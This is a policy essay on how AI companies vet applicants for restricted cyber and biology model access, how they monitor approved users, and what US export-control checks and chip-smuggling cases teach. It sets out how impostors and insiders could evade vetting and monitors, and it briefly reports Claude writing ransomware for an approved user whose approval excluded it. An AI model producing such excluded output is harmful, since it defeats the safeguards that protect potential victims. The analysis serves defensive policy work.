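Most of the controls Anthropic takes on trust deal with stolen sessions and malicious employees. It can see a key's expiry date on its own system, but not whether a tester's laptop has malware protection or whether anyone called her last employer.

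An attestation still makes an honest firm review its own arrangements before it applies, and it gives Anthropic a clear reason to remove a firm that lied. It helps less when a firm is honest but mistaken. A security manager may sincerely attest that everyone uses a company laptop without knowing that two testers use their own.

Outside audits could replace some of this trust. An in-house red team applying for Red Team Access can submit an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both of which involve an independent auditor examining the organisation's security controls. But Anthropic also accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for discovering a security flaw, which is evidence of its skill but not of how well it secures its own devices.

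## Can an applicant's purpose be checked?

An AI company can't directly check what an applicant intends to do. It can only check for things that honest applicants are more likely to have than hostile ones: an employer, a record of past work, and a description of the planned work that fits both. Checking for them keeps out many impostors but does little to stop someone who really has the job and plans to misuse the access, so Anthropic and OpenAI also monitor what people do after they get in.

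### Why a name does not reveal an intention

A passport check can confirm an applicant's identity, but it would give the same result if she planned to sell any exploits she developed. Background checks miss people who have bad intentions but clean records, and people whose intentions change later, as they do when employers use them.

In cybersecurity, a company can partly replace the question of purpose with one about permission, because a break-in is a crime unless the system's owner authorised it. OpenAI limits its cyber program to defensive work on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test. A reviewer could check this by asking for a signed contract or proof of control over a web domain, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to do so for each target. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems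 approves each test in advance, and apparently relies on that confirmation. Even a check on every target would miss a tester who works on a copy of the software on her own machine and later attacks somebody else's copy.

No one in biology can make the work acceptable by consenting to it, as a system's owner can in security testing. The nearest substitute is an institution that supervises the researcher, so the biology programs rely more on institutions.

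### What Anthropic asks of security teams

For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants different evidence from each of four kinds of applicant. Some of this evidence concerns CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. A CVE credit names whoever found a flaw, and a CVE Numbering Authority is an organisation authorised to issue entries. FIRST is an international association of incident-response teams, and CREST accredits testing firms and certifies individual testers. CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO are British and American government schemes for approving firms that assess security.

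| Applicant | Evidence | What it shows | How a hostile applicant could still have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red team (needs all) | Cybersecurity section of an annual report, ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, SOC 2 Type II report, or paid bug bounty program at least a year old | The employer has a security program | A corrupt employee can use her employer's |
| | Name of the team, its lead and its rough size | Someone is responsible for the work | The lead may be the one misusing it |
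| | Confirmation that someone approves each test | The team has promised to get permission | Break the promise |
| | Testers' certifications, published work or a redacted test report | The team has the skills | Attackers have them too |
| Established testing firm (needs one) | CVE Numbering Authority listing or full FIRST membership | Other security organisations recognise the firm | Join the firm or buy it |
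| | CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO accreditation | An outside body has assessed the firm | Join the firm or buy it |
| | Recent CVE credit | The firm found a flaw | Find one |
| Smaller testing firm (needs all) | Business registration at least a year old | Nobody set the firm up last week | Wait, or buy a dormant company |
| | Public information about its services | The firm advertises testing | Put up a website |
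| | Two testers with certifications | Two people passed the exams | Hire them |
| | Redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year | Someone probably paid for a test | Forge it, or use an accomplice as the client |
| Government red team (needs all) | The same as an in-house team, without proof of a security program | A skilled team exists and promises to get permission | Work for a government that also hacks others |

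An in-house team at a critical-infrastructure operator must also supply the operator's listing in its sector's registry. An impostor would struggle to fake the listing, but it isn't evidence about any particular employee.

Anthropic makes forgery harder by asking for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's own page. A screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An impostor can't easily add himself to an accreditation body's directory, so such links are fairly strong evidence that a credential wasn't simply invented. Redacted test reports are much weaker evidence because there is no public original to compare them with, and the redactions remove the details that a reviewer could most easily verify.

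The requirements are also uneven, since a small firm without a recognised credential must produce four kinds of evidence, while a firm with a recent CVE credit needs only the credit. An impostor with some skill would therefore do better to find one flaw in an obscure program and report it under his company's name. Project Glasswing's results suggest that AI models have made such flaws easier to find, so the credit is probably becoming a weaker sign of an established business. Anthropic warns that the listed evidence doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer can still reject a firm with one minor credit and no visible clients.

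A government team is the clearest case in which true evidence doesn't settle whether to grant access. A state hacking unit could honestly name its lead, produce its certificates and confirm that its superiors approve every operation, but Anthropic would still have to decide whether it wanted that government to have the capability.

Descriptions of the work matter most in the lowest tier, Defense Access, where Anthropic requires no proof of past work. They also mattered under the older, single-level program. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September approval email that its recipient made public, Anthropic told the applicant it had adjusted his account's safeguards to allow the cyber uses he had described. Applicants for Specialized Access have a harder task because they must list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access, and only someone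 who knows the work well could write a convincing list.

Asking for more documents mostly removes impostors and leaves corrupt insiders. In another invented example, 10,000 people apply, including 40 impostors and 10 real security staff who plan to misuse the access. The company asks for a document that 80% of real security staff, honest or not, can produce and 10% of impostors can fake. It then asks for a second document with the same rates, independent of the first.

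| | Honest applicants | Impostors | Corrupt insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 9,950 | 40 | 10 |
| Passed one document | 7,960 | 4 | 8 |
| Passed both | 6,368 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

Insiders make up a fifth of the hostile applicants but about 94% of the hostile applicants who get access. Requiring a second document turns away almost 1,600 more honest applicants and stops about five more hostile ones. A company that already requires one good document may therefore gain more from monitoring its users than from requiring another.

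### What OpenAI asks of biologists

OpenAI has a biology program for its mainline models, separate from GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to show the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, as well as a research purpose consistent with the organisation's mission.

Proof of affiliation keeps out a stranger who falsely claims to work at a vaccine institute, but not a corrupt researcher who works there. Requiring authority to apply is potentially more useful because it should bring a second person into the decision. The applicant has to declare that she can sign for the organisation and has obtained the necessary internal approvals. If OpenAI confirms this with someone else at the institute, a rogue employee has to deceive her superiors too, but if it accepts her signature alone, it is relying on her word.

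Checking whether a request fits an organization's mission works best where the danger is lowest. It would catch a marketing agency that wanted help growing viruses. But a virology institute could want the same help for reasons that fit its mission, and a hostile member of its staff could give those same reasons. The approved uses are also broad enough that a dishonest applicant could easily find one that suited their employer. They include vaccine development, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably covers investors assessing a biotech company.

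OpenAI's contract terms do more to guard against misuse by insiders. The customer must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider risk and a named person who oversees use of the program. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. False information on the form is a material breach of contract, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms. A university has good reason to take these terms seriously because it has an endowment and a reputation to protect, but a front company of the kind export-control officials have long dealt with has almost nothing to lose.

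GPT-Rosalind's access conditions also mostly describe the organisation, although individuals will type the prompts. There are two exceptions. Reviewers looked for a credible use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), and a government ID check followed the preview's application form, OpenAI's *Request access*. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which weakens safeguards on the model itself.

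### Which biology questions should depend on vetting

A company can reduce the harm from admitting the wrong applicant by limiting what admitted applicants can access. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, propose a way to do this in *BioTIER*. They divided 542 prompts, written by fifteen specialists, into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Example | Who should get answers |
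|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | How to obtain live high-risk pathogens | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | General methods for engineering viruses | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary techniques, and general facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

Under this scheme, an impostor who passed as a scientist would get access to the middle set but not the worst material. The researchers also tagged prompts about pathogens on government control lists, so that a company could refuse to answer them even for verified scientists. OpenAI's practice is broadly similar. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an earlier scheme for selected institutions, which gave approved users more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocked anything associated with weaponisation.

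Marshall and colleagues name four difficulties in giving verified scientists access to the middle set:

- people share credentials;
- institutions differ in how they oversee research and how well they can monitor it;
- a company has to verify intent as well as identity;
- applicants can spoof the check.

Hardware passkeys and better forgery detection would help with shared credentials and spoofing. Uneven oversight is harder to deal with, because a "verified scientist with institutional oversight" could work at a university with a full-time biosafety office or at a start-up whose founder approves his own experiments. The paper offers no method for checking intent and calls for more work on it. Its authors note that other fields already verify users through their institutions, but that nobody has systematically applied this to AI and biosecurity.

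In biology, as in cybersecurity, a refused applicant may be able to use another model instead. When Marshall and colleagues tested their prompts on 52 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets. They did not measure whether its answers were accurate, and a weaker model may give a would-be attacker bad advice.

### Who could vouch for an applicant

An AI company can see how an applicant uses its model and can cut off her access immediately. But it knows much less about her laboratory or her clients, and it has a commercial reason to approve paying customers. Outside parties could supply some of the information and impartiality it lacks.

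A professional body such as FIRST or CREST is better placed to judge whether a firm does real security work. Anthropic treats membership or accreditation as one piece of evidence, and neither body appears to have a formal role in its decisions. The credential covers the firm's standing or competence but doesn't guarantee how each employee will use an AI model. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic told the body whenever it removed a member for misuse, and the body could then expel the firm. A firm that depends on its accreditation to win other contracts would then have a strong reason to supervise its staff.

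A university can know even more about a particular project. A supervisor sees the researcher every week, and a biosafety committee can ask why she needs a certain virus. But these committees mainly review laboratory experiments, so they may never see a project that consists of questions to a model.

It can also be unclear who at the university should decide. *After the Award* (2026), a study of public programs that give academics access to AI, describes an "authorization gap" between a company's award to a researcher and her institution's permission for the work she plans. The programs' documents may omit this step, while the university's policy may require a review without showing how to get a decision. A company might then believe that the university had vouched for a project that nobody there had reviewed. An honest researcher could also wait for an approval that no office knows how to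 give.

A government has information that no company or university can match, including intelligence about front companies and foreign agents. It can also prosecute people who lie to it. Government help probably matters most for Specialized Access, where the US government takes part in every review. Anthropic's guidance for applicants doesn't name the agency involved or explain who makes the final decision when the company and the government disagree.

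But governments have their own interests and can change their minds quickly. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 over safety concerns, then let the company supply some "trusted" American firms two weeks later. By 1 July, the Commerce Department had given permission to reactivate Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). Defenders in other countries would have reason to worry if one government decided whom to trust. In biology, OpenAI has extended access to GPT-Rosalind to US agencies and selected allied partners, provided they have approved public-health or biodefence missions.

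A company would learn most by combining three sources. A university or professional body could confirm that the work is real, a government could look for hostile connections, and the company could check its own records to see what the applicant does with the access. Using all three would be far too slow for hundreds of thousands of Defense applicants. It is more realistic for the top tiers, where the possible harm is greater and Anthropic already accepts longer reviews.

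### Judging people by what they do after admission

Monitoring has a great advantage over vetting because it deals with conduct instead of promises. A corrupt insider can have perfect papers, but he eventually has to ask the model for what he wants. Monitoring also continues after the application, so it can catch someone whose intentions change later. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy paper on giving defenders better access than attackers, accordingly treats monitoring as a separate part of the technical infrastructure, alongside identity checks and limits on what a model will do.

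OpenAI relied particularly heavily on monitoring customers' use of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it was still supposed to refuse malicious requests for help making a weapon. OpenAI also chose not to use automated monitors that block dangerous answers as the model produces them. The main safeguard was vetting customers, and OpenAI then looked for use materially inconsistent with their approved purpose.

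A company can also use an applicant's description of its work to check later requests. Reviewers may be unable to tell whether a laboratory that says it studies crop disease is lying. But if its staff later ask about human viruses, OpenAI can compare those questions with the application and demand an explanation. A liar then has to stay close to his cover story or choose a broad one at the start, so companies have good reason to insist on specific descriptions.

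Comparing an applicant's use with their stated purpose fails when harmful work looks just like the approved work. A criminal approved for penetration testing would write exploits, as a real penetration tester would. Neither a monitor that reads prompts nor a filter that blocks them can easily distinguish the two users' requests.

Suppose a company has 5,000 approved users, five of whom are hostile, and every user runs 20 sessions a month. Its monitor flags half of the hostile sessions and 1% of the honest ones. The monitor would then produce about 50 correct flags and 1,000 false ones a month, so a reviewer who checked the flags one at a time would find a hostile user behind about one in 21.

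Counting flags by user would help separate hostile users from honest ones if false flags fell at random, but they probably don't. If they did, each hostile user would collect about ten flags a month, while most honest users would have none. Instead, the same 1,000 false flags could all come from 50 honest exploit developers who set off the monitor in every session. Each of them would have 20 flags, twice as many as each attacker. The reviewer would still have to find out whether the target's owner had agreed, which the conversation may not reveal.

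Monitoring also requires the company to keep records. Anthropic says some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, its staff can't read the conversations it retains, except through a controlled process, such as when an automated system flags something. This protects honest users' privacy, but misuse that never triggers a flag will probably never reach a human reviewer.

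Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November, moves some of the review to the customer (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's staff then have to handle the alerts. They know which tests their firm has authorised, so they can clear up many false flags faster than Anthropic could.

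Relying on a firm to review alerts about its own staff works badly if the insider is on the security team. Most people with access to restricted cyber capabilities are security staff, and a firm would naturally ask that same team to review the alerts. In a small firm, one person might both use the capabilities and review the alerts. As Chan and colleagues observe, logs are only as useful as the processes that examine them. A firm could send alerts about its red team to its legal department or an outside auditor, but they would find it harder to tell a suspicious exploit from a routine one.

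Neither company claims that these measures offer complete protection. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the identity and use-case requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards.

There is no publicly confirmed case of an approved participant using one of these programs to carry out an attack. The Discord group that reportedly used Mythos Preview had no approval to do so. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, an approved member of Anthropic's older program reports that Claude still wrote ransomware for him although his approval excluded it, but this was a demonstration. A real case could easily stay hidden, since the victim would find the exploit without learning which model wrote it or whose account requested it.

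## What export-control checks on end users show

Governments have tried for decades to check whether foreign buyers of sensitive products are who they claim to be and will use the products as promised. AI companies have much the same problem with applicants, so the American export-control record is useful evidence of how well vetting works against organisations that set out to deceive. Most of that evidence is discouraging. Smugglers have allegedly used false paperwork to obtain billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI hardware, and officials visit so few buyers that a dishonest one can reasonably hope to avoid a visit. The comparison is weaker after delivery, because an AI company can monitor how a customer uses its model and cut off access.

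### The checks on a controlled export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls American exports of dual-use goods, including advanced chips. A sale can involve up to five checks, but many sales skip the third because they don't need a licence.

| Check | Who does it | What it involves | How a dishonest buyer gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | Buyer | Names the user and the purpose, and promises not to pass the goods on | Lie |
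| List screening | Seller and government | Compares the buyer's name with government blacklists | Use a new company |
| Pre-licence check | US official | Visits the buyer before the government decides on a licence | Rent a convincing office |
| Post-shipment verification | US official | Visits after delivery to find the goods and see how the buyer uses them | Show the official something else |
| Duty to act on warning signs | Seller | Looks into anything suspicious before shipping | Find a seller who wants the sale badly |

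The two visits are end-user checks, which American agencies call end-use checks. An official who can't complete a check, perhaps because nobody answers the door, can nominate the buyer for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies whose honesty the bureau could not confirm.

The seller's duty matters most when the sale needs no licence, because the government may not see the sale until the goods have left. Under US rules, a seller who deliberately ignores a warning sign can be treated as knowing what it chose not to find out. An obvious warning sign would be an order for a thousand servers from a small trading company with no data centre. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, notes that one chip rule added eight such "red flags" to help exporters spot risky transactions.

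Chip factories have a stricter duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave them objective tests for spotting risky orders and required more reporting on newer customers. If a chip designer without approved status orders an advanced logic chip, the factory must presume the chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless specified evidence shows otherwise. AI companies treat exploit development similarly.

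Sellers can face large fines for exporting to restricted buyers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security fined Applied Materials $252 million for exporting chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist. It also fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exporting chip-design tools to listed parties.

### How many checks officials make

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-user checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of them. According to findings in a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, the bureau had only 11 such officers as of 2025. If that number held for the whole year, they averaged nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week, often while covering several countries. The bureau says it is now adding many more enforcement staff.

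Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before a licence decision. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it visited the buyer beforehand for roughly one application in 560. It presumably decided nearly all the others from documents, databases and intelligence, as an AI company does.

The State Department runs a separate program, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defence exports, and staff at American embassies usually make its checks. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal 2025 and closed more than 350, of which 27% were unfavourable. The same firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than one-third were unfavourable in fiscal 2024.

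Checks in 2025 most often had an unfavourable result because the buyer refused to cooperate, which happened in 55 cases. In 29 cases the department had damaging information about a foreign party or judged it unreliable, and in 20 it couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. In nine cases it couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed.

Commerce's results appear better than State's mostly because Commerce counts differently. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 80% favourable, 6% unfavourable and 14% "unverified", meaning they couldn't complete the check. Commerce counts a buyer who refuses to cooperate as unverified, while State counts that buyer as unfavourable. Combining Commerce's unfavourable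 and unverified checks gives about 20%, a fairer comparison with State's 27%, although the two departments also check different goods and different buyers.

### Why the failure rate is not the diversion rate

Officials choose to check buyers who already look suspicious, so these checks don't show that a fifth or a quarter of all controlled exports go astray. The State Department uses a watch list of about 295,000 entities to flag possible checks. Commerce Department specialists search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments.

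Suppose buyers divert 1,000 of 100,000 shipments, or 1%. Officials check 500 suspicious shipments and find that buyers diverted 100 of them. The failure rate among checked shipments is 20%, twenty times the true rate of diversion. If officials got better at choosing shipments and found 200 diverted ones among the 500, the failure rate would double without any change in the amount of diversion. The fall in the share of Blue Lantern checks with unfavourable results is therefore poor evidence that buyers became more honest.

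In South and Central Asia, the share of checks with unfavourable results rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year. A few bad results could explain the jump, since the region accounted for only 4% of the checks the State Department began in 2025, or about 16.

The ratings also contain errors in both directions. Five of Blue Lantern's unfavourable results were for insecure storage, which isn't diversion. A favourable rating may mean only that the buyer fooled the inspector. Nobody can work out the real rate of diversion from either program's ratings.

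Targeting is still the right policy, because random checks would be almost useless at this scale. Commerce selected 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, against about 9.35 million exports, or one for every 14,600. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods that didn't need inspection. But if officials had chosen at random, a smuggler making 100 shipments would have had a 0.7% chance of being checked at least once. If good targeting made each of those shipments 100 times likelier to be checked, the chance would be about 50%. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how well officials choose which shipments to check.

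### What auditors found

The inspector general found that the bureau's specialists chose targets haphazardly. Most of those interviewed didn't know about or use the bureau's main guide to picking targets, and none carried out risk assessments. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. They looked through millions of records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". An audit in 2020 had already criticised the lack of a consistent method.

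The bureau also kept poor records of its checks. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that the central system lacked supporting records for 111 of them. Staff later produced additional documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they couldn't find anything, not even the report of the visit. Supervisors sometimes assigned the final rating without seeing the photographs or shipping documents the inspector had collected.

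A buyer who failed a check could often carry on as before. Of 94 unverified results, 15 never led to an entry on the bureau's internal watch list, and 19 led to one only after the auditors asked. One entry took 706 days. In another case, the buyer ignored the bureau's request and was supposed to be in Hong Kong but had no premises there. The inspector recommended adding the buyer to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

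A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), examined the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong. It found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out, on goods worth about $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors, partly because the bureau's software couldn't alert them to overdue checks. The bureau accepted both recommendations and flagged the buyers in the 23 missed cases for extra scrutiny.

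An AI company should find this failure easy to avoid, because its software can refuse a banned customer automatically, without anyone having to remember to add a name to a list. It is harder to recognise the same people when they return as a different company.

Staff from the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, made some of Commerce's checks on firearms exports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the two agencies had no guidance on separating these potentially conflicting duties. An AI company has a similar conflict when it vets people who want to pay it.

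More money hasn't solved these problems. The bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but GAO found that the bureau still had no long-term workforce plan. In *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), GAO concluded that the State Department should also improve how it investigates and reports foreign partners' violations of the terms on which they receive American arms.

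### Two diversions of AI chips

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men over what the bureau calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. They were a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged scheme:

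- A Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself.
- The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records showing that it was the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the sales.
- Super Micro shipped the servers to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

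The check that the scheme passed was therefore the seller's own review of the end user. That review partly worked. As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

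The real servers had allegedly gone to China by the time auditors came to see them in August 2025. The conspirators had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working physical replicas. They prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and surveillance cameras recorded the work. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection but have not said whether it succeeded.

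Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

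If the allegations are true, a longer end-user form would have made little difference, because people at Super Micro were helping the buyer fill it in. An AI company could have the same problem if a salesperson coached a large customer through its application. Separating the people who sell access from those who approve it would help, but Super Micro had a separate compliance team, and a board member allegedly worked against it.

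In the other case, from Taiwan, the check that failed was at customs. Prosecutors there indicted nine people in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes a five-part strategy for exploiting and avoiding customs controls on the way to China. The accused allegedly helped forge documents to cover up the exports, and they include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). These are still allegations, and the two cases may not be fully independent examples, since Slashdot's headline connects this one to the American case.

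### Front companies, transshipment and hidden owners

A front company exists on paper to buy for someone else. It may have a genuine registration, a bank account and a director with a valid passport, so it can pass any check that only verifies documents. A blacklist doesn't stop its owner either. The bureau added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025, but a smuggler can probably set up a new company much faster than officials can investigate and list the old one.

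Transshipment means sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. The sale to the third country looks ordinary, and the exporter may never learn that the goods were sent on. After the United States began refusing licences to send high-risk goods to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department's specialists had to look for exports to other countries that might be forwarded to those two.

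The government has now extended licensing to some of these routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Officials will see an application before many of these chips are exported. But they will judge nearly all the new applications on paper too if they continue to visit only about one applicant in 560 before deciding.

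Hidden ownership is harder to detect than a false destination. A company in Singapore may belong to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a Chinese firm on the Entity List. A patient investigator can trace this chain if the registries are open. But a local businessman may instead hold the shares in his own name under a private agreement with the real owner, and there may be no public record of that arrangement.

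A reviewer who can't find the owner can still ask whether the buyer has a plausible use for the goods. Company-1 allegedly used false leases as evidence of such a use, so a reviewer would do better to check with someone the buyer doesn't control, such as the landlord or the electricity supplier. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm at the source for the same reason.

### Rules about who owns the customer

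Until recently, putting a company on the Entity List did not automatically restrict its subsidiaries. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. About six weeks later, it suspended the rule for a year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce. The suspension therefore doesn't show that the rule was unworkable, and whether the rule returns in January may depend more on diplomacy than on smuggling.

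Anthropic also announced its own ownership rule in September 2025. It bars companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China.

| | Commerce's Affiliates Rule | Anthropic's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Share that triggers it | 50% or more | More than 50% |
| Whose shares count | Parties on certain US government lists | Any company headquartered in an unsupported region |
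| A joint venture split 50–50 with such an owner | Covered | Not caught by the percentage alone |
| Position in early December 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Not affected by the suspension |

Anthropic's rule covers far more companies, because most Chinese firms aren't on any American blacklist. It is also simpler in one way, since Anthropic needs to know only where the owner is headquartered, not what the owner has done.

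Both rules depend on finding the owner, and an owner can evade both by keeping its stake just below the threshold. A Chinese parent could keep 49% of the shares and sell the rest to a friendly investor. The reported percentage would be accurate but would reveal little about who controls the company. A reviewer could ask who appoints the directors and who lends the company money, but that takes skill and more time than a two-day review of an ordinary application is likely to allow.

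### Making cloud providers check their customers

Someone who can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. A Chinese company could train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving any hardware across a border, which makes the problem much closer to controlling access to AI.

Under the November rule, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips they know are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

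*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing capacity. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that work as one system are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer's computing between neighbouring buildings. But a customer might still rent a smaller amount from each of several unrelated providers, none of which would see the total. AI companies have the same problem with resellers.

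A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, even if it had no such plan when it bought them. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, those without one may face export restrictions. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details could change.

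The new rule is much narrower than a general duty to identify customers. It mainly concerns ownership and large amounts of computing power, so an individual criminal who rents a few chips to run an open-weight model falls far below its threshold. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, somewhat as banks do, but it had not finalized that rule by the end of 2025.

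### How far the comparison goes

The export record is most relevant to tiers of AI access open only to organisations. A front company that can produce leases, invoices and a warehouse full of fake servers could also produce a website, a client reference and a redacted test report. Staging a convincing penetration-testing firm would probably cost far less than replicating thousands of servers, though few attackers have a $2.5 billion incentive to do it.

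The bureau has too few inspectors to visit most buyers, and Anthropic couldn't visit most applicants either, but it could visit a few in the top tier. A visit would show whether a firm has an office and people who can talk sensibly about their work, though a buyer with notice can prepare, as the dummy servers show. A surprise video call with a randomly chosen team member would be cheaper and perhaps harder to stage.

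An AI company has more control after approving a customer than an export official does. Every request to a restricted model passes through the company's systems, so automated monitors can examine all of them, while an export official sees a server only during a visit, if there is one. The company can also end access immediately, whereas a diverted server can be used to train models for years after investigators learn where it went. An AI company can therefore correct a mistaken approval sooner, provided that its monitors detect the problem. They will detect less if the customer is reselling access to strangers, and the company can't recall an exploit that the model has already written.

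Smuggling servers also leaves traces that misusing a login doesn't. Someone has to pay for the servers, store them, repack them and ship them, and each step involves people and records that investigators can find later. Someone with a login can send it abroad in a second at no cost. If an AI company misses a deceptive applicant at the start, there is no later customs check that could catch them.

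Finally, the government can punish people. The bureau's investigations led to 65 criminal convictions of individuals and companies in fiscal 2025, though these included gun and drug cases as well as technology smuggling. Prosecutors charged each of the three defendants in the Super Micro case with a conspiracy that carries up to 20 years in prison. An AI company that wants someone prosecuted has to persuade the authorities to take up the case.

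## Which legitimate users are refused

AI companies refuse legitimate users for two reasons. Some belong to a category that the rules exclude, such as individuals or people in certain countries. Others meet every rule but fail the check because the software or a reviewer makes a mistake. A better camera test or a fair appeal can help the second group, but the first group can get access only if the company changes the rule.

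The companies publish most of the rules, so it is fairly clear whom the rules exclude. Mistaken refusals are much harder to count. In a US government study of nearly 4,000 people, the best of five commercial identity checks rejected about one genuine person in ten. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a comparable figure for its own program.

### Individuals and small firms

Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, so even a freelance penetration tester with twenty years' experience can't use its models to develop exploits.

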